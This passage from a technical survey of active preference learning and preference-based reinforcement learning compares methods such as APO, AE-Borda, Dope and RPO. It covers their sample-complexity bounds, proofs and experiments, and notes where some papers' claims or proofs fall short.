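An optimal design achieves the same d/T for its most uncertain prompt. If users' prompts follow the distribution the learner samples from, the average loss of a uniform learner is therefore also at most of order d√(κ/T). In these bounds, active selection improves the guarantee for rare prompts but not the rate for the average user.

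### A random opponent: the method of Mehta et al.

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed an active method for the same worst-prompt criterion. Its algorithm, AE-Borda, estimates the Borda score of each answer, which is the probability that a person prefers it to a randomly chosen answer to the same prompt. The algorithm selects the prompt for which the best attainable score is most uncertain, and compares that prompt's most promising answer with a random one. The outcome is an unbiased measurement of the promising answer's Borda score, so ordinary regression methods apply.

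For linear functions, Mehta and colleagues prove a suboptimality bound of order L₁d/√T, up to logarithms. Here L₁ is a constant for which an answer's shortfall in reward is at most L₁ times its shortfall in Borda score. L₁ = κ always suffices, because the slope of the link function is at least 1/κ. With that choice, reaching suboptimality ε takes on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithms. Das and colleagues present the factor √κ in their own suboptimality bound as an improvement.

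With few answers per prompt, L₁ can be far smaller. Suppose that each prompt has K answers and that one of them falls short of the best by Δ. The random opponent is one of these two answers with probability 2/K, and those cases alone make the difference in Borda score at least (2σ(Δ) − 1)/K. If gaps never exceed R, it is enough to take

L₁ = KR/(2σ(R) − 1),

which is about KR for large R. For two answers and a largest gap of 8, L₁ is 16, compared with κ = 2,983. The number of comparisons then contains L₁² = 256 instead of κ² ≈ 8.9 million, and even Das and colleagues' single factor of κ is larger.

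The weakness of AE-Borda's guarantee is that it may require a much larger dimension d. Mehta and colleagues assume that the same class of functions describes both the rewards and the Borda scores, which they acknowledge is a stronger assumption than usual. As Das and colleagues point out, a Borda score is a nonlinear function of the rewards, so it is generally not linear in φ(x, a). The assumption does hold if every prompt–answer pair has its own feature, but then 10,000 prompts with two answers each give d = 20,000. APO doesn't need this assumption and keeps the original d.

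Das and colleagues also object that Mehta and colleagues compete only with the Borda winner, the answer with the highest Borda score. Das and colleagues compete with the Condorcet winner, the answer people prefer to every other answer. The two winners can differ when preferences do not come from a reward function. But Mehta and colleagues assume a reward function with an increasing link, so the answer with the highest reward is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner. They also measure suboptimality in rewards.

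In practice, a random opponent can waste questions, because comparing a sensible answer with a meaningless string of words provides no useful information. For language models, Mehta and colleagues draw the opponent from a fine-tuned model. They combine the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and test it on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B with four datasets. The method beat uniform selection, especially late in training, but they describe the results as somewhat noisy because they could run only a few repetitions.

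### Optimal designs for ranked lists

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) fixes all questions before the first answer arrives. There are L questions with K answers each, and a person ranks all K answers to a question at once according to the Plackett–Luce model. The paper's method, Dope, extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single feature vectors to lists and computes how often to ask each question. With d features, there is always an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions (55 for ten features), however many are available. If the budget is larger than the number of questions in the design, people have to rank the same lists repeatedly, so the analysis depends on their answers being independent, as it does for P2R.

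The bound on the squared error in the predicted gaps is of order K⁶d²/n for n rankings, which for pairs of answers corresponds to d²/ε² comparisons. The curvature factor is missing because Mukherjee and colleagues limit the weights and features to length at most 1, which keeps gaps below 2 and κ below 9.5. They use the estimation theorem of Zhu and colleagues, so a version for larger rewards would contain κ².

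Das et al. also give a less extreme example of the problem with uniform sampling. All questions but one have the same features, and only that one gives information about the second feature. Under uniform sampling it receives n/L of the rankings, and the bound on the squared error becomes dL/n instead of d²/n, which is about 330 times larger with three features and 1,000 questions. The error still shrinks as n grows, but the number of rankings needed increases with the size of the pool.

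Dope also differs from APO in its goal, which is to order all answers to every question correctly, whereas APO's policy only has to pick the best one. In their experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues use APO as a baseline and count the pairs that each method puts in the wrong order. They simulate the rankings with a Plackett–Luce model instead of collecting them from people, and in the last two experiments they fit the model's weights to real preference data.

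| Data | Answers per question | Features d | Queries used by APO | Queries Dope needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

The comparison on the first two datasets favours Dope, because APO queries one pair at a time while Dope receives a full ranking. On the Anthropic data both methods compare two answers, and Dope still needed less than a third of the queries. APO and uniform sampling were among the methods closest to Dope there.

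### The experiments of Das et al.

Das and colleagues report much larger gains over random selection. In their first experiment, GPT-2 learns to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier replaces the human labeller and always prefers the more positive text. They train reward models on subsets of a pool of 5,000 comparisons, chosen either by APO or at random, and test them on 2,000 further comparisons. The model trained on the 5% of the pool selected by APO (250 comparisons) was more accurate than the one trained on a random 40% (2,000 comparisons).

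They then fine-tuned GPT-2 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For APO, they used the reward model trained on 10% of the pool. For random selection, they used the most accurate reward model, which was trained on 40%. The classifier rated the APO model's texts higher than the random-selection model's in 60% of cases. In a separate test against the original fine-tuned GPT-2, APO also had a higher win rate than a version of Mehta and colleagues' method.

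The second experiment uses single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers and the language model gemma-2b. An existing reward model based on Mistral-7b supplies the true rewards. Das and colleagues sorted the available comparisons by reward gap and built a training pool of 8,000:

| Reward gap | Share of available comparisons | Share of training pool |
|---|---|---|
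| −1 to 1 | 43% | 56% |
| 1 to 3 | 38% | 31% |
| Above 3 | 19% | 13% |

They chose this mix, with its many close comparisons, to show why careful prompt selection matters, and expected random selection to do worse on it. APO's reward model was more accurate for budgets of up to 4,000 comparisons, whether it collected them in 5 or 20 batches. After PPO training with reward models based on 2,000 comparisons each, APO won 60% of the direct comparisons on 2,000 test prompts. The Mistral model that had defined the training rewards also determined the winners.

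Unlike the algorithm in Theorem 4.3, the tested one selects by V instead of H, takes gradient steps instead of computing the exact maximum likelihood estimate, and uses the last estimate instead of the average. It also chooses among given pairs of answers and produces the policy with PPO, using a penalty to keep it close to the original model. The analysis with V shows that selecting by V and using the last estimate do not weaken the bound.

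Choosing questions in batches can weaken APO. It ranks all pairs by uncertainty at the start of a batch and takes the top ones without updating V in between. If 100 prompts have nearly the same features and the largest uncertainty, a batch of 100 consists entirely of near-duplicates. The learner could avoid this by updating V after each choice, which takes no extra human time because the update doesn't depend on the answers.

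Neither experiment varies κ or d, so neither tests how the number of comparisons grows with them. For the IMDb experiment, the theorem's bound is also far too large to be informative. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 features in its last layer, so 250 comparisons cannot cover all directions. Since κ is at least 4, d√(κ/T) is at least 97. APO probably succeeded with so few comparisons because sentiment depends on a small number of directions in feature space. Accuracy and win rates are also averages over prompts, whereas both theorems concern the worst prompt.

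### Later work on active selection

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise the worst-prompt criterion because it ignores the order of all answers below the best one. They also argue that APO wastes questions by choosing them only according to how uncertain a gap is. A confidence interval from 3 to 9 for a gap is wide, but the better answer is already known. Their greedy algorithm chooses the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

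They compare the two rules on a problem with d separate directions, where the reward gap is 1 in all but one of them and ε in the last. Finding the sign of the small gap takes about 1/ε² answers. APO's rule divides its questions almost evenly among the directions, so it uses about d/ε² in total, while the rule of Zhao and Jun uses about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This advantage applies when the goal is to order every pair. A learner that only has to find an ε-optimal policy can get the last direction wrong, because the mistake lowers the reward by exactly ε.

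Other work tries to reduce computation or avoid assuming linear rewards. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, choose small groups of items from a large collection for people to rank. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 items out of 100, so they search random subsets of the possible groups instead of all of them. *ActiveDPO* (2025) criticises both APO and AE-Borda for assuming a linear reward, and uses the language model itself to select data for DPO.

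*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection in DPO training on freshly generated answers. The experiments trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's data and a second dataset. Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per update. Its one benefit appeared when one of the models, Gemma-2B, was trained for harmlessness. Some runs with random selection badly damaged that model's general abilities, and active selection avoided this.

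Oh and colleagues tested a different rule from that of Das and colleagues, so their results do not directly contradict the earlier ones. Their rule picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. A rule based on Fisher information would tend to avoid such pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current model are already varied enough for random selection to work well. That fits the calculation above, in which uniform sampling is as good as an optimal design for the average prompt.

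## Exploring with random rewards: the method of Schlaginhaufen et al.

APO searches a list of all possible comparisons, but a large Markov decision process has too many pairs of policies to list. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this search in their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO). In each round, the learner draws a reward function at random, uses the RL oracle to find a good policy for it, and asks a person to compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

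### Thompson sampling instead of a search

RPO is a form of Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options whose rewards are uncertain. The learner draws one reward function at random from those still plausible and acts as if it were true. An option with an uncertain reward sometimes gets a high value in the draw, so the learner tries it and the uncertainty shrinks.

Optimistic methods get the same effect by searching. They look for the policy and the weights in the confidence set that together give the largest advantage over a comparison policy π′. For an ellipsoid of radius β around θ̂, this means maximizing

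⟨θ̂, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩ + β‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹}

over all policies π. The second term is the convex function that makes REGIME's search hard, and it appears because the method optimizes the weights and the policy together. With fixed weights θ, the learner only has to maximize ⟨θ, φ(π)⟩, which is an ordinary RL problem. Thompson sampling fixes the weights by drawing them, so one call to the RL oracle per round is enough.

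### The pure-exploration variant

RPO has two variants. The one with a guarantee for the final policy only explores, and in round t it goes through these steps:

1. The learner draws weights θ̃_t from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance β_t²V_t⁻¹, where β_t is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid.
2. The RL oracle returns a policy π_t whose value is within 1/√T of the best possible for the weights θ̃_t.
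3. The learner runs π_t and the previous policy π_{t−1} once each, and a person compares the two trajectories.
4. The learner adds the outer product of their feature difference to V and refits θ̂ by maximum likelihood.

After T rounds, the learner averages its estimates θ̂_t and calls the RL oracle once more with the averaged weights to obtain the output policy π̂.

Because the Gaussian has mean zero, the drawn rewards do not reflect what the person wants and only steer the learner towards directions it has rarely compared. Suppose there are two features, V is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the policies can reach every point of the unit disc in feature space. The second drawn weight then has ten times the standard deviation of the first and is larger in absolute value in 94% of draws. The policy therefore usually makes the second feature close to 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the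 weight. About half the time, the previous draw had the opposite sign, so the two trajectories differ by almost 2 in the second feature and the comparison is informative. Otherwise the trajectories are nearly alike and the comparison reveals little, whereas REGIME's greedy rule would always choose a pair with opposite values of the second feature.

The pure-exploration variant doesn't need a person to answer in every round, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list this requirement as a drawback of RPO. V depends only on the features of the trajectories, and β_t only changes the scale of the drawn reward, so the answers don't affect which trajectories the learner collects. People could therefore compare all T pairs at the end, as in REGIME. A single fit to all the answers could also replace the average, for the same reason as in the version of APO that selects by V.

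### The proof of Theorem 3.5

Theorem 3.5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) = O(√(κd³ log³(dT/δ)/T)).

The proof starts with the averaging argument of Das and colleagues, which bounds the suboptimality by the average of ⟨θ\* − θ̂_t, φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)⟩ over all rounds, plus the error of the RL oracle. Each inner product is at most β_t times the largest uncertainty ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V_t⁻¹} over all pairs of policies. APO keeps this uncertainty small by querying the pair that attains it. RPO doesn't identify that pair, so the proof has to show that random draws come close to it often enough.

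By the triangle inequality, the largest uncertainty of any pair is at most twice the largest uncertainty of a pair that includes π_{t−1}. Define

f_t(θ) = max_π ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π_{t−1})⟩.

The maximum of f_t over the ellipsoid ‖θ‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t is then β_t times the largest uncertainty of a pair that includes π_{t−1}. Computing this maximum is the same intractable problem as before, but only the proof uses the maximum.

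The main step is to show that f_t(θ̃_t) reaches this maximum with constant probability. Choose coordinates in which the ellipsoid is the unit ball and the draw is a standard Gaussian vector z. As a maximum of linear functions, f_t is convex, so it has a maximizer z̄ on the surface of the ball and lies above its tangent plane at z̄. This plane does not fall in the direction of z̄, because otherwise f_t would be larger inside the ball. Whenever ⟨z, z̄⟩ ≥ 1, the drawn reward therefore has at least the value at z̄. The product ⟨z, z̄⟩ is a standard normal variable, which exceeds 1 with a probability of 16% in any number of dimensions. (The paper uses a cruder bound of 8.6%.)

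Since f_t is never negative, its average over the draw is at least 16% of the maximum, and the maximum is at most 6.3 times the average. Apart from the oracle's error, f_t(θ̃_t) equals ⟨θ̃_t, φ(π_t) − φ(π_{t−1})⟩, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds by

‖θ̃_t‖_{V_t} · ‖φ(π_t) − φ(π_{t−1})‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

The second factor now refers to policies that the learner runs. Because the norm is convex, this factor is at most the expected uncertainty of their trajectories. The average of that expected uncertainty is at most of order √(d/T), by the elliptical bound for random trajectories.

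This argument requires π_{t−1} to be fixed before the draw in round t. Wu and Sun (2023) had already compared consecutive policies for this reason in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. They also recommend comparing consecutive policies in practice, because two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy becomes deterministic.

### The third factor of d

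The length of the draw, ‖θ̃_t‖_{V_t}, is where the bound loses a factor compared with APO and REGIME. To reach the boundary of the ellipsoid in one unknown direction with constant probability, the Gaussian needs a standard deviation of β_t in all d directions. Its total length is then about β_t√d, whereas the proofs for APO and REGIME need only β_t. With β_t of order √(κd), the product is

√(κd) · √d · √(d/T) = √(κd³/T),

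so the number of comparisons rises from κd²/ε² to κd³/ε². Whether randomized methods have to pay this factor is a question for lower bounds.

The constants are also large. In the earlier example with ten features, a largest gap of 8 and ε = 0.1, the formula κd³/ε² gave about 300 million comparisons. With B = 4, feature differences of length at most 2, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound at the end of the proof falls below 0.1 only after about 3 × 10^17 comparisons. The probability of 8.6% alone contributes a factor of 137. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding growth rates, but not for planning how many comparisons to collect.

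### What the RL oracle costs

Each of the T oracle calls can take many episodes in the environment. A typical tabular algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε′² to reach an accuracy of ε′. For the accuracy of 1/√T in step 2, it therefore needs on the order of T episodes per call and T² in total, or κ²d⁶/ε⁴.

The proof doesn't require this much accuracy. The oracle's error adds at most three times its own size to the suboptimality, so an error of ε/6 in each call uses up only half of the permitted ε. The total then falls to T/ε², or κd³/ε⁴ episodes. (Both figures leave out the numbers of states and actions, the horizon and the size of the drawn rewards, which can be much larger than the real ones.)

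A learner could also explore the environment once without any reward and use the resulting model for every oracle call. Schlaginhaufen et al. call this theoretically efficient, but note that practical RL algorithms such as PPO do not work this way. RPO would also lose one advantage over REGIME, because both methods would then need a reward-free exploration phase. Its remaining advantage would be computational, since it never has to search over pairs of policies.

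### The regret variant and the method of Wu and Sun

The second variant of RPO centres the Gaussian at the current estimate θ̂_t instead of at zero. The drawn rewards then resemble the person's preferences more and more closely, and the policies improve during learning. Theorem 3.4 bounds the regret of this variant by

R(T) = O(√(κd³T log³(dT/δ))).

The proof splits the loss of π_t into two parts. The first is the error of the drawn reward on the two policies the learner runs, which the confidence set and the elliptical bound control. The second is the amount by which the drawn reward underestimates the best possible advantage over π_{t−1}. An optimistic algorithm makes the second part zero or negative in every round, while RPO does so only with constant probability, by the same argument as above. Comparing with the previous policy adds almost nothing to the regret, because that policy's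 loss was already counted in the previous round.

Wu and Sun were the first to combine sublinear regret with polynomial running time for preference feedback. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, is for linear Markov decision processes and has to learn the transition probabilities as well as the reward. It adds Gaussian noise to the estimated reward and to the estimated future value of every action, then computes the best policy by dynamic programming. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, its regret is

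Õ(ηT√d + d³H^(5/2)·√((κ + B²)T) + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)(κ + B²)^(3/2)),

where η is a threshold that determines when the learner asks a question.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues quote this bound as d³√(κT) and present their d^(3/2) as an improvement in the dependence on dimension. However, PR-LSVI's regret includes the regret from learning how the environment works, which RPO leaves to the oracle. The sizes of the two noise terms suggest that this explains the whole gap between d³ and d^(3/2). The noise in the reward has scale √(d(κ + B²)). Multiplying by √d for the length of a Gaussian vector and by √(dT) for the elliptical bound gives d^(3/2). The noise in the future values is larger by a factor of d^(3/2)H^(3/2), which raises the power of d to 3.

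The quoted form also omits the last term, which doesn't grow with T but is very large. With ten features and eight steps, so that gaps can reach 8, the √T term exceeds it only after about 2 × 10^23 rounds.

PR-LSVI queries a pair only if two reward functions drawn from its current Gaussian would differ on the pair's reward gap by more than η on average. Wu and Sun suggest estimating this average from many draws, but for a Gaussian it has a closed form, 1.13 times the scale of the reward noise times ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}, where z is the feature difference and V contains only the pairs that people have compared. PR-LSVI therefore queries a pair when the same uncertainty that APO maximizes exceeds a threshold.

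The closed form also gives a tighter bound on the number of questions. Each question has a squared uncertainty of at least order η²/(d(κ + B²)), and by the elliptical potential bound the squared uncertainties sum to at most about d. The learner therefore asks at most Õ(d²(κ + B²)/η²) questions, compared with Õ(d⁴(κ + B²)²/η²) in the theorem. A larger η reduces the number of questions but increases the regret through the term ηT√d. For η = 1/√T, which keeps the regret at order √T, both bounds exceed T, so neither guarantees a saving.

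### Asking in batches

In the regret variant, each answer influences the next draw, so people have to answer in every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce this burden with a third algorithm, LRPO-OD ("lazy" RPO with optimal design). It keeps the estimate, the Gaussian and the comparison policy, which is the best one for the current estimate, fixed for a while. In each round, it draws a new reward from the Gaussian and stores pairs of trajectories without asking about them.

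The learner keeps track of the matrix W that V would become if people compared all the stored pairs. The batch ends when the determinant of W is more than 1 + C times that of V. The learner then selects pairs with the greedy rule that REGIME applies to policies. It stops when comparing the selected pairs would raise the determinant of V to that of W, or when it has selected as many pairs as the batch contains. People then compare all the selected pairs in parallel.

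Suppose that V is the identity matrix and that a batch contains 10 pairs with feature difference (1, 0) and 90 pairs with difference (0.1, 0). Asking about all 100 pairs once would raise the determinant of V to 11.9. The greedy rule reaches 12 with 11 questions, one for each of the 10 pairs with the longer difference and a repeat of one of them. Like REGIME's design, the greedy rule does not account for the curvature of the link function.

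Theorem 4.1 bounds the regret of LRPO-OD by O(√((1 + C)κd³T log³(dT/δ))) and the number of batches by about d·log(T)/log(1 + C). With ten features, a million rounds, C = 1 and features scaled as in the earlier example of the elliptical bound, the limit is 166 batches. The proof of this limit wrongly assumes that the greedy selection always reaches at least the determinant of W, but the selection can end earlier if it runs out of questions. The standard guarantee for greedy selection ensures only 63% of the best possible increase in log det V. The corrected limit is about 263 batches, and the regret bound changes only by a constant.

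The theorem does not guarantee fewer questions in total. A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues, which both papers cite, shows that learners with regret of order √T need on the order of T questions in the worst case. Theorem 4.1 also does not apply to the final policy, because it covers only draws centred at the estimate.

| Algorithm | Centre of the Gaussian | When people answer | Proven bound, up to logarithms |
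|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, pure exploration | 0 | every round, or all at the end | suboptimality √(κd³/T) |
| RPO, regret variant | current estimate | every round | regret √(κd³T) |
| LRPO-OD | estimate after the last batch | once per batch | regret √((1 + C)κd³T) |

A lazy version of pure exploration would probably have the same guarantee as Theorem 3.5 up to a constant, since the bound for batches can replace the elliptical bound in the theorem's proof. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues test such a version but do not state a theorem for it. REGIME, which they cite, already lets people answer in parallel, although they describe LRPO-OD as the first method for online preference-based RL to do so.

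### The Cartpole experiments

All experiments use one simulated task, in which the learner moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The task's built-in reward function generates the preferences, so no people take part. PPO serves as the RL oracle, with 30 training steps per round. Each run has 30 rounds of five trajectory comparisons, or at most 150 in total, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues repeat every experiment ten times.

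The main experiment tests the regret variant. RPO, its lazy version and LRPO-OD all performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward and needed far fewer comparisons than the other two. An appendix reports the same test with pure exploration. The policies used during training were poor, as the theory predicts, but the final policies again came close to PPO with the true reward, and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest comparisons.

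PPO with the true reward used about 4.9 million reward values, while the preference-based method used at most 150 yes-or-no answers. The latter probably needed more simulation, though, because it ran 30 rounds of 30 PPO steps, or 900 in total, while the 4.9 million reward values appear to correspond to only 50 steps.

The experiments do not show how much the random draws contribute, because they include no baseline that follows the current estimate. The size of the noise also differs from the theory. In the experiments β_t grows from about 1 to 3.4 and doesn't depend on κ or d, while the radius in the theorems is of order √(κd). The experiments cover only one task, so they can't confirm how the number of comparisons grows with κ or d.

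### Was it the first guarantee of its kind?

Schlaginhaufen et al. believe that RPO is the first algorithm, among those that learn from preferences or from rewards, to combine randomized exploration with a last-iterate guarantee. The claim depends on this combination, because last-iterate guarantees alone are not new. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) reports them with high probability for approximate dynamic programming, and in expectation for policy-gradient methods and Q-learning.

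A competing result comes from Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, which first appeared in January 2025, before the RPO paper. Their algorithm, PSPL, starts from a prior distribution over rewards and transition probabilities and updates it with an existing set of N comparisons. In each of K episodes it draws two complete models from the current distribution, computes the best policy for each, and asks a person to compare one trajectory from each policy. At the end it outputs the best policy for the most probable model. For S states, A actions and H steps, Theorem 4.4 bounds the suboptimality of this policy by

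Õ(√(δ₂S²AH³/K)),

where δ₂ shrinks exponentially with N if the person who made the earlier comparisons was competent.

This bound is Bayesian, meaning that it limits the average suboptimality over problems drawn from the prior. Its proof uses the fact that, given the data, the true model and the model the learner draws have the same distribution. A learner can satisfy such a bound and still do badly on a problem that is unlikely under the prior. Theorem 3.5, by contrast, holds for every θ\* with ‖θ\*‖ ≤ B. The claim of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues could therefore be correct if it refers only to guarantees of this stronger kind.

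The bound for PSPL also contains no κ, but the proof does not support it. The proof compares the value of a policy under a drawn model and under the true one. These models differ in both rewards and transitions, but Agnihotri and colleagues bound only the difference in transitions.

A problem with one state, one step and two actions shows that the missing part matters. Suppose the rewards of the two actions differ by 0.5 on average under the prior, and people choose the better action in only 50.01% of comparisons, so that δ₂ is close to 1. After 10,000 comparisons the theorem's bound is 0.08, but the learner loses 0.25 on average. Its choice is nearly random because random fluctuations in the answers are about 50 times larger than the signal. Wu and Sun also analyse a Thompson-sampling algorithm with a Bayesian bound, and the reward part of that bound does contain κ.

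In their conclusion, Schlaginhaufen et al. claim more broadly that theirs is the first PAC guarantee for a randomized algorithm in RL. This is true only if the learner must compute and output a single policy. The regret bound for PR-LSVI holds with high probability, so it already gives a PAC guarantee for a mixture of the learner's past policies. Theorem 3.4 likewise gives a bound of order √(κd³/T) for a mixture, the same rate as in Theorem 3.5. Pure exploration achieves this rate without storing and mixing up to T policies.

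## The guarantees on a common scale

The bounds for P2R, REGIME, APO and RPO contain different powers of κ and d. Later papers also compare their bounds with two older results, which bound regret instead of the suboptimality of a final policy.

### Two earlier regret bounds

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gave one of the first regret guarantees for comparisons of whole trajectories. In each round its algorithm, LPbRL, rules out every policy that some other policy beats for all weights in the confidence set. It then runs the two remaining policies whose feature difference is most uncertain. The features describe a whole trajectory and need not be sums over its steps. The reward can therefore depend on the order of events, and the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier.

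If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the κ-dependent part of the regret is of order κd√T. For an unknown tabular environment, Theorem 2 gives

R(T) = Õ(κd√T + H²√(|S||A|dT) + H^(3/2)·|S|√(|A|dT)).

The usual conversion gives (κ²d² + H⁴|S||A|d + H³|S|²|A|d)/ε² comparisons. The terms with |S| and |A| count as comparisons because people make a comparison in every round, including those when the learner is mainly finding out how the environment works.

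The paper's bounds depend on κ in the theorems, on √κ in a remark after Theorem 1, and on neither in the abstract. The proof supports only the linear dependence, because the confidence radius includes a term of order κ√d that the remark omits. Replacing this radius with the newer radius of order √(κd) would justify the remark's √κ. In the abstract's bound for known transitions, SHd√T, S appears to be the limit on the norm of the weight vector rather than the number of states, since the theorem does not depend on the number of states.

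Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, extend this approach beyond tabular environments. Their algorithm, PbOP, estimates preference probabilities directly, without a reward function. They assume that people prefer some policy to every other at least half the time. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists if policies may be randomized. In the linear case the preference probability is a linear function of d known features, and the regret over K episodes is

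Õ(d_P√(HK) + d√K),

where d_P is the number of features that describe the transitions.

This bound contains no κ because it measures regret in preference probabilities. For the link σ(x) = 1/2 + x/κ, a policy that falls short by 0.01 in probability falls short by 0.01κ in reward. Reaching suboptimality ε in reward therefore takes κ²(d² + Hd_P²)/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms. If reward gaps never exceed R, a linear link can have κ = 2R, whereas κ for the logistic link grows exponentially with R. At R = 8, the values are 16 and 2,983.

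With a logistic link, κ appears in the bound even when regret is measured in probabilities. Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension of such models by order dr², where r is the ratio of the link's steepest slope to its flattest, which equals κ/4. Their general theorem then gives regret of order κd√K.

The two ways of measuring regret can also favour different policies. Suppose policy A always earns a reward of 2, while policy B earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average, 4, but in the Bradley–Terry model people prefer A's trajectory in 53% of comparisons. PbOP would therefore favour A if these were the only two policies. The two measures cannot disagree in this way with a linear link, because the average preference probability then depends only on the average rewards.

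### The comparison table

The table omits constants, logarithms, the horizon H and the bounds on weights and features. The last three rows are converted from regret bounds, so they describe the average loss of a policy drawn at random from those the learner has used.

| Method | Human comparisons | Trajectories | Quantity bounded | What the method assumes | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
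| Wang and colleagues, P2R with OMLE | κ²d³/ε² | as many as OMLE needs with true rewards | suboptimality | RL algorithm that tolerates label errors of ε/√d | not in general |
| Wang and colleagues, P2R with UCBVI-BF | κ²d²/ε², with d = \|S\|\|A\| | \|S\|\|A\|/ε² | suboptimality | tabular environment, comparisons of single steps | yes |
| Zhan and colleagues, REGIME | κ²d²/ε² | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²)/ε² pairs | suboptimality, average start | reward-free exploration, search over policy pairs | not in general |
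| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, RPO | κd³/ε² | one pair per comparison, plus those of the oracle | suboptimality, average start | RL oracle | yes, given the oracle |
| Das and colleagues, APO | κd²/ε² | none, one-step problems only | suboptimality, worst prompt | list of all answer pairs | yes, for a finite list |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, LPbRL | (κ²d² + \|S\|²\|A\|d)/ε² | one pair per comparison | regret in reward | search over policy pairs | not in general |
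| Chen and colleagues, PbOP | (d² + d_P²)/ε² | one pair per comparison | regret in preference probability | linear preferences, search over policy pairs | not in general |
| Wu and Sun, PR-LSVI | κd⁶/ε² | one pair per comparison | regret in reward | linear Markov decision process | yes |

Some newer results can't be summarized by a single leading term. For one-step problems, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proves a regret bound whose √T term depends on the slope of the link function at the best actions. The worst-case factor κ appears only in a separate term κΓ_T, where Γ_T depends on the problem. If Γ_T grows at most logarithmically, κ multiplies 1/ε instead of 1/ε² in the sample size.

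### When random exploration needs fewer comparisons

Dividing the count for RPO by the count for REGIME gives

(κd³/ε²)/(κ²d²/ε²) = d/κ.

According to the published bounds, RPO therefore needs fewer comparisons only when κ exceeds d. Because κ grows exponentially with the largest reward gap, it exceeds d once the gap passes about log d. That threshold is 2.1 for ten features, 4.6 for 100 and 6.6 for the 768 features in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2.

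The next table shows the values of the formulas for one case on each side of the threshold, with ε = 0.1 and constants and logarithms set to one. The largest gap is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

| Method | Formula | d = 10, κ = 57 | d = 100, κ = 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2R with OMLE | κ²d³/ε² | 3.2 × 10^8 | 9.0 × 10^9 |
| REGIME | κ²d²/ε² | 3.2 × 10^7 | 9.0 × 10^7 |
| RPO | κd³/ε² | 5.7 × 10^6 | 9.5 × 10^8 |
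| APO | κd²/ε² | 5.7 × 10^5 | 9.5 × 10^6 |

In the first case, RPO needs about a sixth as many comparisons as REGIME. In the second, it needs more than ten times as many, because the third factor of d increases the number more than the second factor of κ does.

The crossover disappears if the sharper counts derived earlier replace the published ones. REGIME then needs fewer comparisons than RPO by a factor of d for every κ. Its count in the first case falls to 5.7 × 10^5, the same as APO's, and the count for P2R with OMLE falls to 5.7 × 10^6, the same as RPO's. RPO's remaining advantage over REGIME is that it avoids the search over policy pairs.

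### Trajectories counted as comparisons

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare REGIME's trajectory pairs with RPO's comparisons, which exaggerates RPO's advantage. In the first case, with 1,000 states and 10 actions, REGIME needs about 10^10 trajectory pairs but only 3.2 × 10^7 human comparisons. RPO needs 5.7 × 10^6 comparisons, about 1,800 times fewer than REGIME's trajectory pairs but only 5.7 times fewer than its human comparisons. RPO's oracle also needs about 5.7 × 10^8 episodes, even before counting the factors for states and actions.

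They quote the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues as κd√T, which omits the regret from learning the transitions. They quote the bound of Chen and colleagues as d√(HT), which merges the two dimensions and applies √H to both terms, although only the transition term contains it in the original bound.

In an extension by Chen and colleagues, the number of trajectories and the number of answers scale differently. The learner runs n policies in each episode, and people compare every pair of the resulting trajectories. If we consider only the preference part of the bound, the number of episodes needed for an average loss of ε is proportional to 1/(n²ε²). Each episode provides n(n − 1)/2 answers, so the total number of answers hardly depends on n. Increasing n from two to ten cuts the total number of trajectories by a factor of five but increases the number of answers by a factor of 1.8.

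### Different meanings of κ and d

The same task can have different values of κ in different papers. Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 4, trajectory features have length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most 4. Zhan and colleagues define κ over gaps up to the largest total reward, 4, so κ is 57. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define it over all weight vectors and feature differences within the length limits, which allow gaps up to 8, so κ is 2,983.

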